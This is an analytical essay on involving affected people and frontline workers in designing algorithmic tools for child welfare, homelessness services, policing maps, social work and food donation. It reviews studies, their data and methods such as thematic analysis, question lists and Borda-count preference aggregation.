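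Stapleton and colleagues grouped similar codes into themes, such as "labels and stigmatization", and published only the themes most relevant to readers at a conference on fairness in computing. They left out some that were specific to child welfare and had no bearing on models or future design work. Every research paper has to select, but a comment that matters a great deal to a parent and to an agency can be left out at this stage because it does not interest computer scientists.

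Their summary table gives each of its 18 entries one line, without showing how many participants made each suggestion. Two people suggested a tool that advises teachers and doctors when not to report a family, while ten demanded that demographic details and postcodes be kept out of the models. The paper's text lists the participant numbers behind each suggestion, so readers can count them and see who agreed with whom. The counts don't show how much support each suggestion had across the group, because nobody asked all 35 participants about every suggestion.

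### Who chooses, and who can check

The researchers made these choices, and their backgrounds differed from the participants' in ways that could matter. Most of the child welfare study's researchers are White or Asian academics with little personal experience of the system, although one is Black and Latina and works in it. The participants were mostly caseworkers or Black and Latina mothers. On the homelessness team, two researchers had briefly been homeless.

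At least two people on the homelessness team coded each transcript, including whoever had run the session. They discussed disagreements and did not calculate how often they had agreed, which is standard in reflexive thematic analysis because it treats the researchers' interpretation as part of the work. A second coder can catch careless labels, but two academics can still both misunderstand someone who has slept rough for ten years.

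After the analysis, Kuo and colleagues checked their interpretation of quotations with the participants, who alone could say whether they had been understood. This protects people against having their words twisted, but someone who sees only her own quotation cannot tell what the team left out or which heading it put the quotation under.

Participants can also start checking the notes earlier, during the session itself. *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) describes sessions in which agency staff and advocates proposed questions an agency should ask before it starts an AI project. A researcher typed each idea onto a shared online board, frequently asked whether the note was right, and let participants edit it or add their own. This takes almost no effort, but it covers only the recording of ideas, because the researchers merged and sorted the notes between sessions.

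To make the later stages checkable, an organiser could number every comment and list the numbers beside each requirement that draws on it. Anyone could then see which comments had not contributed to a requirement. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a proposed framework for policymakers, includes a similar "argument log" of arguments, judgements and counter-judgements. Such a log would preserve an objection even if it was rejected.

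If participants are identified only by number, they stay anonymous, but the agency can't reply to them individually. A third party, such as the parents' organisation that helped with recruitment, could keep the list that matches numbers to people and pass on the replies. A public statement is a weaker substitute. CDT's *To AI or Not to AI* (2025), a guide for public agencies, recommends documenting decisions about AI and communicating them to the public. This is worth doing, but the woman who talked about six open cases would have to find the document and work out whether it addressed her comment.

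### What residents and police asked of a crime map

A participant's question can show what they would need to know before accepting a tool, or that the tool addresses the wrong problem. Organisers tend to treat it simply as a gap in the participant's knowledge and respond with an explanation.

Haque, Saxena and colleagues (2024) collected reactions to a crime map in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, between May and August 2019 for *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*. They recruited 39 residents without relevant training, 14 people with a background in software or data science, and seven police officers. Of these 60 participants, 29 were aged 18 to 21.

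Researchers rarely get access to the mapping software that police departments use, so the team built its own version. The user picks a month between 2012 and 2017 and chooses robbery, larceny or motor theft. The program places a small mound on the map at the site of each recorded crime and adds the mounds together, so that crimes close to each other form a peak, or hotspot. Users can change the shape and width of the mounds and how the program measures distance, which allows 48 different maps of the same crimes.

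Each participant estimated the number of hotspots on three maps, then placed five circles where patrol cars should go. Each circle represented the area one car could cover. An interview followed.

Many residents asked about the purpose of the map. One wondered whether it would send police "where they can make the most money" from fines instead of where people were in danger. Another questioned whether a larger police presence made anyone safer. A third asked who would enter her personal data, where, and who could access it. Several also saw uses for the map, such as choosing a neighbourhood to live in.

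The technical participants were more concerned with the analysis. One described a loop in which more police in an area write more tickets, which then justify sending even more police. He also asked, in effect, who would challenge an analyst with a doctorate who called the map efficient and fair.

The officers wanted to know why crime was rising in a particular place. One asked whether gangs were active on a certain street because it lay on the border between two police districts or because the department had put too few resources there. Another asked what had led to a call. The officer explained that callers sometimes report a man as suspicious but cannot say why, that this usually means he is Black, and that the department has to send someone anyway.

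An analyst could answer almost none of these questions from the map alone. It shows where recorded crimes cluster, but not why they happened, whether a patrol would have prevented them, or how many similar offences in the suburbs ended in a warning. Other data, such as the origin of each call, could help the analyst answer some of the questions. To find out whether patrols deter crime, the department would need an experiment or a careful comparison. No data can guarantee that the police will not use the map to raise money; that would take a rule and somebody with the power to enforce it.

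None of the seven officers changed the settings, even when the researchers urged them to, while many residents and technical participants experimented freely. Haque and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information one sees. The officers may also have found the settings useless. They wanted to draw district boundaries, see links between types of crime and read notes from investigations, none of which they could do by changing the width of a mound. The researchers also report that the officers overestimated the number of hotspots, but they used the map's own output as the correct count, so an officer who knew of a dangerous junction that the program had smoothed away would have counted as wrong.

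The study's closing design guidelines present the officers' wishes as features that a developer could start building immediately. The residents' main guideline records that they wanted more transparency and questioned the objective of crime mapping. Another guideline adds that residents should be able to challenge the motivation behind a system, but does not explain how. The researchers took the residents' doubts about the motive seriously and gave them a prominent place in the findings. But these doubts are harder to turn into requirements than the officers' feature requests, because whoever is in charge has to answer them.

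### Lists of questions

Several research teams have compiled lists of questions so that people do not have to invent them on the spot. Each list was written for a different user, and its questions depend largely on who that user is.

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) wrote a question bank for designers of AI products. They began with existing techniques for explaining models and worked out which questions each could answer, such as why a model made a prediction, why it did not make a different one, and what would have to change for the result to change. They added questions about the training data, the output and the model's performance, for nine categories in all. Designers can answer a "why" question by displaying how much each factor contributed to the result. To answer a question about what would have to change, the software looks for a small difference that would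 have produced another result.

The team then interviewed 20 designers and other staff at IBM about what the users of their products ask. The interviews produced 170 questions, 124 of which fitted the categories. The researchers set aside 22 of the other 46 as too specific to one product, such as a request for an article summary. They sorted the rest into five new kinds, including questions about how a system changes over time, what its terms mean and what other people have experienced with it.

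The question bank covered nearly three quarters of the questions the designers reported, a good result for a list that started from the available techniques. But the designers were speaking for their users, and all of them worked for one company. They ranked questions about accuracy near the bottom, particularly for users without a background in AI and for less critical decisions. A parent might well rank accuracy near the top, since a mistake about her family could lead to an investigation. She might also ask who decided to score her and whether she can refuse. None of the nine categories covers those questions.

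A follow-up paper, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021), develops the link from question to explanation into a full method. The design team collects users' questions, chooses a matching technique from a guide, and designs and evaluates the explanation against the same questions. The paper demonstrates the method on a tool that predicts adverse events in health care. The method is sensible when people want an explanation. It would serve the parent with six open cases less well, because if she asked why they counted against her, she would get a chart of how many points they had added.

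The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit is for people outside the organisation that runs a system. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), a study of how such toolkits portray the work of AI ethics, describes it as a resource for community groups and their advocacy. Without waiting to be invited to a workshop, an advocate can use it at a public meeting to ask questions that an agency's own designers might prefer not to ask. But according to Kawakami and colleagues, the toolkit helps people examine systems that already exist, and by then the agency has spent money and has a decision to defend.

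The Situate AI Guidebook is meant for an earlier stage, when an agency is still deciding whether to develop or adopt a tool. Kawakami and colleagues wrote it between November 2022 and June 2023 with 32 people: seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers and 11 community advocates. The researchers contacted 19 human services agencies, and four took part. Participants first suggested their own questions, then commented on those from earlier sessions. The finished guidebook has 132 questions in four parts. The sample questions here are paraphrased.

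| Part | Questions | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and intended use | 52 | If the tool did its job perfectly, what problems might that create elsewhere? |
| Societal and legal considerations | 38 | Can the people affected by the tool take legal action? |
| Data and modelling constraints | 18 | Has the meaning of the data changed over time? |
| Organisational governance | 24 | Who would ideally monitor the tool, and who actually will? |

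The question about what the data mean matters because the meaning of a recorded term can change over time. In child welfare records, for example, "reunification" may not always have meant that a child went back to a parent. If so, a model that treats old and new entries alike would learn from two different kinds of events as if they were the same.

The guidebook's 132 questions are too many to discuss in an afternoon, so it recommends a shorter selection, such as 19 of the 52 about goals, and lets participants add others. A facilitator notes the answers and disagreements, then fills in a report with the group's recommendation, the reasons for it, any remaining tasks, and the main arguments against it with a response to each. The agency is supposed to publish the report, invite comments at meetings and online, and say what it will do about them. The researchers originally wanted each group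 to reach a consensus, but dropped this goal after participants told them it was impractical. The change was probably an improvement, because people who have to agree may keep their objections to themselves.

Advocates were the largest group of contributors, but this first version of the guidebook is for discussions among agency staff. The researchers say that bringing in community members will need more work. They also suggest that only AI practitioners need to attend the session on data and modelling. The homelessness study is a good argument against this, since people who had slept rough found serious faults in the housing model's data. The guidebook itself includes a question about who should be involved in deciding which data to include.

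### Four things a question can change

Suppose a parent asks, "Why do my old cases count against me?" An agency could respond in at least four ways, and the usual methods record some of these responses better than others.

| Response | What the agency might do | How well the usual methods record it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation on screen | Show how much the old cases raised the score | Well: the question bank matches "why" questions to this kind of display |
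| Change in the data | Stop counting cases that began with the family asking for help | Fairly well, if someone who knows the data reads the comment |
| Rule of use | Forbid staff to investigate because of old cases alone | Badly: it belongs in a staff manual, which the developers do not write |
| Decision not to build | Score no families, and use the records to review the agency's services | Worst: a list of features has no place for it |

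Thematic analysis can record a refusal perfectly well. Stapleton and colleagues reported calls to scrap the models, and even the whole child welfare system. The loss comes afterwards, when someone converts themes into requirements, because a requirement for a tool assumes that there will be a tool. Rules of use get lost for a more mundane reason. The developers regard them as policy, and the managers who make policy may never see the workshop's results. (Official records can drop objections too, even when the researchers have kept them.)

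A form with separate spaces for conditions of use and for reasons not to proceed would help. The guidebook's report partly does this with its section for counter-arguments. More simply, the facilitator can describe the four responses to the parent and ask which she had in mind. She may want more than one, or she may want only the explanation. If she wants only the explanation, a researcher who reported her question as opposition to the tool would misrepresent her too.

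### Do the lists change decisions?

Agencies need to ask more questions before they start. Kawakami and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which used a fraud detection system for more than two years before realising that over 90% of its accusations were false. But a good list of questions does not guarantee a better decision, and Kawakami and colleagues left the guidebook's effect in practice to future research. The four agencies that helped to write it planned to pilot it.

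Newer guides cover the same stage. The Center for Public Sector AI's *AI Ready* (2024) helps health and human services agencies judge early proposals by their value, technical feasibility, risk of bias and plans for responsible use. In CDT's guide, agencies identify a problem and possible solutions before they consider whether AI is a viable one, which should make it easier to choose something else. Both guides give advice on how to decide, but that advice isn't evidence that agencies decide better when they follow it.

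In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) ran a limited test of a similar method. They analysed 774 examples of AI in use, 261 of them cases of harm, and drew up seven charts for comparing the performance a proposed tool would need with the performance its developers could realistically expect. A preliminary check on six case studies suggests that the charts can help identify serious risks, but the researchers applied the charts themselves, and no agency had to decide whether to cancel a project. They sought feedback on the charts from about 20 academics, five data scientists and three designers, so people harmed by such systems influenced the method mainly through written accounts of what had happened to them.

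An analyst who helped with the guidebook gave an example that shows the limits of a list of questions. Agency leaders had asked for a model to find fraud in cases where nobody suspected any. The analyst's team could see that the model would accuse many innocent people and produce more referrals than staff could investigate, and tried to talk the leaders out of it. A written list might have brought up the team's objection sooner and put it on record, but the leaders would still have been free to overrule it.

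The guidebook's criteria for success are better communication among staff, earlier attention to resources, priority for social and ethical concerns, and tools designed to fit the workplace. They do not include stopping bad projects, so an agency could meet the first three and still build every tool its leaders had proposed.

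## What do frontline workers add, and where does their view stop?

People who handle cases can often explain why a particular record is misleading, which an analyst may not be able to do even after working out that a fraud model will accuse too many people. For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues observed nine call screeners and four supervisors at Allegheny County's child protection hotline in July 2021. In sessions of about three hours, the staff thought aloud as they took calls, ran the screening tool and decided what to do. They also gave interviews. The study gives a good idea of what such staff could bring to a workshop, though it was not one itself.

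### What workers know about the records

Frontline workers know something about how records come about. One caseworker was reviewing a report about a 15-year-old boy who had not seen a dentist for five years and needed nine root canals. His dentist had known this and never reported the family, and the caseworker thought this was because the boy was White. If that is right, his family looks safer in the county's database than a Black family with the same problem. Other staff described people who report each other in retaliation, and every such call adds to the history of the person reported.

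Workers also create many of the records, and what they enter on a form can differ from what they write elsewhere. *How to Train a Bad Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022) compares scores from the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, which more than 30 US states have adopted, with the notes of caseworkers who used it. The scores did not match the family risks the caseworkers described in their notes. Developers have since reused the assessment in more complex tools, so they may have trained models on answers the workers would not defend.

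The hotline staff could also point to cases where the score was wrong. One family scored 20, the highest score, because of its long history with county services, but the child was already in custody and the caseworker saw no use in investigating the home. A mother of four scored only 11, but the caseworker recommended an investigation because the alleged drug use, an earlier truancy report, the children's bad teeth and their ages were more worrying together than any one or two of them alone. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, GroupLens (2022), a research group at the University of Minnesota, quotes a worker who considered a parent's ten-year-old prison sentence irrelevant. A developer could address at least two of these examples by withholding the score when a child is in custody and excluding old convictions.

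The same staff were less reliable on how the model worked. One caseworker said that a family on welfare would score higher than a comparable family with private insurance, although the version in use by then no longer drew on welfare records. A supervisor pointed out that other records, such as those of public mental health services, could have much the same effect. An organiser can treat a worker's account of a case as good evidence, but should check any explanation of the score with the developers.

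A software fault provided a better test of the screeners' judgment. For about the first year and a half, the tool showed wrong scores for some reports. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), as summarised by Rittenhouse and colleagues, found that screeners were less likely to follow the wrong scores, presumably because these did not fit the rest of the file.

Screeners know much less about what happens after a decision. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that screeners did not learn what became of the families, whether or not the county investigated. Screeners work in a central office and investigators in regional ones. A screener who closes a report may therefore hear of the family again only if somebody makes another report, and this gives the screener little evidence about whether closing reports is usually right. Investigators see the home, and outreach workers in homelessness services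 see who ends up in a tent. A workshop that recruits frontline workers from a single office will miss some of this knowledge.

Senior and newer workers also use risk scores differently. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that senior hotline workers were far more likely than newer colleagues to send a report for investigation, even when the risk score and other case details were the same. Newer workers' decisions were closer to the score. If an agency sends only senior workers to a workshop, the developers may hear from people who rarely rely on the tool, while most of its future users have never worked without one.

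### A 20-point gap and a 9-point gap

Critics of the Allegheny tool feared that the county might one day let it make decisions alone. Cheng and colleagues estimated how that would have affected Black and White children. They took the reports from August 2016 to May 2018 on which screeners had a choice, and applied a hypothetical rule that all children who scored 15 or more, and no others, would face an investigation. They compared the results with the decisions that screeners and supervisors had made when they could see the score.

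Under the imagined rule, the county would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of White children, a gap of 20 percentage points, compared with 9 points under the workers' decisions. Shortly before the paper appeared, the county sent the researchers new data that corrected errors in identifying children and active cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations with the new data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

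| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data: score alone | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20 |
| Original data: workers with the score | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Original data: workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Corrected data: score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Corrected data: workers with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Corrected data: workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

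The main result held after the data were corrected, but the comparison of accuracy reversed. The researchers counted a decision to investigate as correct if a court removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision to close as correct if neither happened. The score alone was right more often than the workers in the original data (51.0% against 46.5%), but less often in the corrected data (48.4% against 50.4%). The researchers no longer think these figures can show which is more accurate. An investigation also changes the chance of both events, and the screeners were asking whether there was food in the fridge and whether a child was in danger now, not trying to predict removals or new reports.

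The corrected data also weaken the case for a cut-off of 15. The researchers chose it partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as the workers ordered. In the corrected data it would have led to about a quarter more, so the comparison is now between a stricter policy and the workers' more lenient one. In the original data, at least, the workers' gap was smaller at every cut-off the researchers tried.

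In the original data, the workers investigated about 68% of the Black children who scored 15 or more and 65% of the White children who did. Below that cut-off, they investigated about 45% of the Black children and 40% of the White children. (These percentages follow from the paper's totals, though one of its printed figures, 29.5%, has to be a slip for about 19.5%.) Black children were slightly more likely to be investigated both above and below the cut-off, so the figures do not show that the workers spotted the tool's racial bias and corrected it. They do not prove that the workers were biased either, because scores within each group may have differed.

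The workers' gap was smaller mainly because they often departed from the score, in both directions and for children of both races. Any decisions that follow a score only loosely will tend to have a smaller gap than the score itself, and random decisions would have none on average. The 9 points are good evidence that the screeners did not simply obey the tool, but the interviews cannot show whether their departures from it were wise. The staff spoke in 2021 about the second version of the tool, while the decisions date from the first. The researchers also showed them figures on the racial gap before asking how they kept decisions fair, which could have encouraged flattering explanations. One supervisor, however, called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome".

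Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the exercise as "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They instead compare workers' decisions before and after the tool was introduced. They estimate that before the tool, reports involving Black children were about 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving White children with the same potential for later maltreatment. If that estimate is right, workers' unaided judgment was also unfair, and an agency cannot assume that involving a worker will prevent unfairness.

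### A trial in Colorado

A randomised trial gives better evidence on what workers can do with a score. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) report the latest results of their trial, which covered 4,681 children in a large Colorado county and ran for 17 months from November 2020. The first time a household came up, a computer randomly assigned its score to be available or hidden, and that assignment held if someone reported the family again.

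Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discussed the new reports and decided which families to investigate (about 30%). When a score was available, someone usually read it out after the team had heard the allegation. As in Allegheny, the score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted a child's removal from home. It did not take the current allegation into account or come with a default decision, and nobody had to consult it. The teams' notes record a score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one.

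The researchers followed the children through statewide hospital records. There were 166 hospital visits for injuries per 1,000 children when the score was hidden and about 132 when it was available. This 21% difference narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also fell, and that result narrowly meets the standard. The researchers had registered the six measures in advance, but not how they would combine them. The evidence is encouraging but not conclusive, and it comes from a research programme led by two of the people who built the Allegheny tool.

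The workers achieved this without following the score. They chose different families to investigate, but no more families overall and no more of those with high scores. Investigators found injuries on 6% of the children they visited when the team had decided without a score, and on about 11% when the team had one. With the score, the teams' notes also mentioned siblings, custody and changes in a family's situation slightly more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history and left them more time to think about the current call. The improvement was concentrated in harder cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

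This bears on how much discretion to leave to workers. Allegheny's default is to investigate the highest-scoring reports unless a supervisor objects. In Colorado, a similar default might have helped teams that worked without scores, because the highest-scoring children they chose not to investigate later had far more hospital visits than average. When teams could see the score, such children did only slightly worse than average, so a default would have added little. But in Allegheny, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the tool narrowed the racial gap mainly among high-risk reports, where the default applies. Neither study directly tested when a default is needed, but a county where teams discuss reports may be able to do without one, while a county where a screener and a supervisor handle each call may need it.

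The trial is weaker evidence on race. Access to the score seems to have reduced investigations of low-risk Black children, but the trial included only 170 Black children, too few to be sure. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant narrowing of differences in health between groups, but the researchers have since traced that result to an error in a statistical command. Their claim that people with a score do better than a score alone is also uncertain, because they had to simulate the algorithm's decisions. Under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the difference in harm to children was too small to distinguish from chance.

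### From sticky notes to a prototype

Given the choice, social workers tend to want AI to do their paperwork. For *Reimagining AI in Social Work* (2024), Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues interviewed 13 people in British social work in early 2023. All of them opposed algorithms that make or guide decisions about clients, but many were interested in software that would cut administration. Only five were frontline workers, and four of those had hardly encountered AI at work. Their distrust came largely from earlier technology that managers had oversold.

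Tan, Soh and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Social Service with AI*, turned such wishes into a working prototype. They partnered with two government-funded agencies in a Southeast Asian country, one serving families and the other young people. Both had already expressed interest in generative AI, software that writes text on request. In November 2023 they held two 90-minute workshops with 27 practitioners. Each began with a demonstration of ChatGPT, including its tendency to make things up. Participants then sat at tables of four to six and wrote answers to a series of questions on sticky notes, spending about five minutes on each question, and grouped similar notes on a board.

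The facilitators first asked participants what a normal day at work looked like and what had been difficult lately, then asked how AI could help. Participants made two rounds of quick sketches of possible tools and then listed their concerns. This order let them describe a problem before thinking about a product, though the opening demonstration had already shown them one.

The researchers then built a simple program on GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from 2023. A worker pastes in notes about a client, picks a type of document and presses a button. In May 2024, 24 practitioners from the family agency, none of whom had been in the workshops, tried it on anonymised files from their own recent cases.

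| What workshop participants said | What the prototype offered | What happened in the test |
|---|---|---|
| They rewrite the same case in several formats for different readers | Reports in the agencies' standard formats | Workers could often copy and paste the result, with corrections |
| They struggle to assemble a case from many pages and may miss warning signs | Assessments of risks, strengths and challenges | Some noticed new angles, but the tool left out a risk of violence |
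| They would like several possible plans to choose from | Plans based on three common approaches to counselling and casework | Newer staff found a starting point, but some plans did not suit the client |
| Junior staff may stop thinking for themselves | No feature | Participants disagreed about how serious this was |
| Inexperienced staff may act on wrong answers | No feature | A senior worker raised the same worry again |

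The tool gained buttons for what participants wanted, but most of their worries were left for the next round of discussion. Everyone in the workshops also mentioned the privacy of client data. Using anonymised files protected clients during the test but did not show how the agency would protect them afterwards. A design team could have turned at least one of the worries into a requirement, for example by making junior workers write their own assessment before seeing the generated one.

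In the test, supervisors wanted to use the program's output as a source of questions to ask junior colleagues about their cases, a use that the published workshop findings do not mention. The test also revealed a serious fault when a worker read the generated assessment of a case of conflict within a family and asked, "Where is the violence?" Participants described such risks as their first priority. A newer model might not make this mistake, but workers spotted it because they knew the case, and a colleague reading only the summary would have missed it.

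Participants also judged the program in sessions of 45 to 60 minutes, with researchers present, and imagined using it at work. Tan and colleagues did not measure whether it saved time or improved any client's situation. Nobody from the youth agency took part in the test, although its staff had made up about half of the workshop participants, and the people who had asked for the features did not get to say whether the program matched what they had meant.

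### Can a language model follow a case?

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes a Canadian project that used language models in work with a large child welfare agency. The agency was concerned that caseworkers were staying involved with some families for too long. Two of the researchers work at the agency.

In the first month of ongoing services, a caseworker and the family draw up a plan with long-term objectives and practical steps. A father might agree to learn to control his anger so that his child grows up in a calmer home. The caseworker then records every contact in notes that soon become too long for anyone to reread. The researchers used Llama 3.1 to pick out the notes that concern the plan's goals. The model can run on local computers, so the files need not leave them. The researchers also labelled the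 same notes by hand to check the model's answers.

The software could help to signal that a case was progressing or had drifted from its plan. It failed to detect developments that take social work training to recognise, which were the ones practitioners would have wanted help with. This counts against the hope that such tools will support judgment as well as clerical work.

This use of AI could serve families better than using it to write reports faster, because a parent who has met every goal has a strong interest in someone noticing. But the model can work only from what the caseworker wrote down. If a father finished his course and the caseworker never recorded it, he would appear to have made no progress.

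### When the worker's interest is not the client's

Workers and affected people agree on many points. In the homelessness study by Kuo and colleagues, both groups said that hospital records are a poor guide to who is in danger, and caseworkers in the 2022 child welfare workshops largely shared the parents' criticisms. The two groups are more likely to disagree about who should have the final say. The Allegheny screeners described their freedom to depart from the score as a protection for families, but parents cannot check how screeners use it.

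Fear of blame can also set workers' interests against those of families. If a child dies after a screener has closed the report, the screener may face an inquiry, while a needless investigation does the family a lot of harm and the screener very little. A worker in a workshop may therefore sincerely ask for a tool that errs on the side of investigating. Staff do not always act on this fear. Supervisors overrode the Allegheny tool for 21% of the children it marked for mandatory investigation.

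Making work easier for staff can increase the risk to clients. A worker who pastes a generated report into a file saves an hour, but any error in the report may stay in the client's file for years and be used as data for a predictive model. When Tan and colleagues asked about staff who might follow the program blindly, one senior worker was fairly relaxed, because it would eventually become obvious that the case was "just a mess". Until then, the client would have to live with the consequences. No clients took part in either stage of that study. Wassall and colleagues also interviewed only professionals, and say that future projects need the views of the people those professionals care for.

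A tool can also do the opposite and protect clients while burdening workers. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare (2023)* argues that the Allegheny tool made decisions more complicated and left call screeners to make up for its biases. An agency that relies on screeners to do this should at least count it as work and give them time for it.

Workers may also hold back, particularly if they have no union to support them. Tan and colleagues put junior staff and supervisors in the same discussion groups, where a newcomer might not want to admit to copying an assessment without reading it. Cheng and colleagues kept their participants anonymous and published few details about them, which was sensible because all 13 worked in one office and the county had given the researchers access. Researchers could easily hold separate sessions for junior staff, or ask what "a colleague" might do with the tool,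 much as the comic strips let homeless people talk about Jamie.

Workers still belong in the workshops. *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (2025), by Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues, connects the neglect of their expertise to the low status of jobs long dismissed as women's work, such as social work, school teaching and home care. Developers who assume that such work takes little skill will not ask how it is done, and will build tools that fail for reasons any caseworker could have told them. But a caseworker who is consulted still speaks from a position of power over the client. Organisers can let clients respond by showing them the workers' favourite idea before anyone builds it. If the idea is a tool that writes reports, organisers could give several parents a generated report about an invented family and ask them to mark every sentence they would dispute if it were about them.

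## How far can participants shape the model itself?

Participants can comment on a tool, as when a parent marks the sentences she disputes in a generated report and a developer decides what to do with her marks. They can also set part of a model's contents themselves, so the program uses what they enter without anyone interpreting it first. Comicboards fall between the two because they collect comments on one design choice at a time, which is narrower than an open discussion but broader than a vote.

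Deciding the model's contents usually involves preference elicitation, which means collecting people's choices in a computable form, such as votes or rankings. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) took this about as far as it can go in *WeBuildAI*, working for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. When a shop or canteen has food about to expire, a dispatcher picks a recipient organisation, such as a shelter or food pantry, and a volunteer drives the food there. Each dispatcher handles more than 100 donations on a busy day. A fifth of the recipients were getting 70% of the donations, mostly because dispatchers chose whatever was convenient.

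The charity wanted a program to recommend recipients for donated food. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time but leaves poorer neighbourhoods with less. Data cannot determine the right balance between need and distance, so somebody had to decide it.

The study had 23 participants, counting one couple as a single participant: all three employees who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Fifteen completed every session. Participants received $10 an hour, about a third of what the child welfare and homelessness studies paid. The people who eat the food did not take part, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that these people rarely know where the food comes from and that the charity had no contact details for them.

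### A model of one person's judgement

The researchers first chose the factors that the program could consider. They kept those that people had mentioned most often in earlier interviews and for which reliable data existed. The eight factors were travel time, the number of clients, access to fresh food, local income, the local poverty rate, the time since the last donation, the number of recent donations, and the type of food.

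Each participant then spent an hour comparing 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and choosing which should get a donation. Suppose a volunteer prefers a pantry 25 minutes away, in an area with 40% poverty, to one 10 minutes away with 10% poverty. If the two are otherwise alike, she has shown that she considers 30 points of poverty worth at least 15 minutes of driving. From dozens of such choices, a program estimates how much weight she gives to each factor and uses the weights to score any new recipient:

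score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₈x₈

Each x is a fact about the recipient, such as its poverty rate, and each β is the volunteer's weight for that fact. The method assumes that her judgement varies a little from one occasion to the next, so it can tolerate some inconsistent answers.

In a second session, participants wrote their own scoring rules by giving points to each factor. They later saw graphs of these rules and of the model learned from their comparisons, without being told which was which, and chose the one that represented them better. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their written rules. Lee and colleagues then tested both kinds of model on 50 new pairs. For the 14 participants with results, the learned models predicted 83% of choices on average, though the least accurate predicted 56%. The written rules predicted 78% on average, and guessing would get 50%.

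The same person sometimes expressed different values under the two methods. One employee thought mainly about travel time when she compared pairs, because the task felt like her daily work, but gave more weight to poverty and income when she wrote rules. She chose the learned model because she found it more realistic. A man from a recipient organisation kept his written rules because he thought a policy should follow from principles, even though the rules predicted 76% of his choices and the learned model predicted 90%. Neither choice was obviously wrong, so it is hard to say that either method simply measures what people want.

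Participants' preferences may also change after the sessions end. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) treats this as a general problem for eliciting preferences computationally. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021) describe a project in *Stakeholder Participation in AI* in which a participant's model would keep voting for an unspecified time, even if the participant had changed their mind.

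### Three recipients and four voters

When a new donation arrives, each participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. If there are m recipients, a voter's ranking gives m − k points to the recipient in position k. With three recipients, first place earns two points, second place one and third place none. The total for recipient a is

B(a) = Σ wᵢ (m − kᵢ(a))

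where kᵢ(a) is the position of a in voter i's ranking and wᵢ is the number of votes that voter i has.

In this invented example, a carload of vegetables could go to a nearby pantry, a shelter a little further away, or a distant after-school club in a very poor area. One voter represents each group.

| Voter | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) | Group's votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
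| Charity employee | Pantry | Shelter | Club | 46 |
| Recipient organisation | Club | Shelter | Pantry | 24 |
| Volunteer | Pantry | Shelter | Club | 19 |
| Donor | Shelter | Club | Pantry | 11 |

If every voter has one vote, the shelter wins with 5 points (1 + 1 + 1 + 2), ahead of the pantry with 4 and the club with 3. Only the donor ranks the shelter first, but nobody ranks it last. If the voters instead have the numbers of votes in the last column, the pantry wins with 130 points, against 111 for the shelter and 59 for the club.

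The charity's algorithm used those votes. All but one participant thought a group's influence should depend on its role, and the figures are averages of what they proposed. Thirteen out of 15 gave the charity's staff the most votes, because the staff knew the whole operation. Each group's members shared its votes equally, so each of the three employees had about 15 votes and each of the eight recipient representatives had three. One employee could therefore outweigh five recipient organisations. The participants chose this arrangement, but the people who depend on the food had no part in it.

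Ariel Procaccia, one of the researchers, explains the choice of a Borda count in a lecture, *Social Choice and AI* (Procaccia, 2026). The models only approximate people's views, but small errors in the rankings are unlikely to reverse the order of two recipients whose Borda scores are far enough apart. The program shows a dispatcher the top 12 recipients and how each group ranked them, and the dispatcher makes the final choice.

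### What the combined rankings did

Lee and colleagues ran the combined algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with those of the dispatchers.

| | Dispatchers | Combined algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index for the number of donations | 68 | 42 |
| Donations going to the half of recipients that got the fewest | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
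| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

A Gini index of 0 would mean that every recipient got the same number of donations, and 100 would mean that one recipient got them all. Picking recipients at random would have scored 32, so distributing donations evenly is not difficult if that is the only goal. The algorithm spread the food more evenly while also sending more of it to poor areas and shortening the typical drive.

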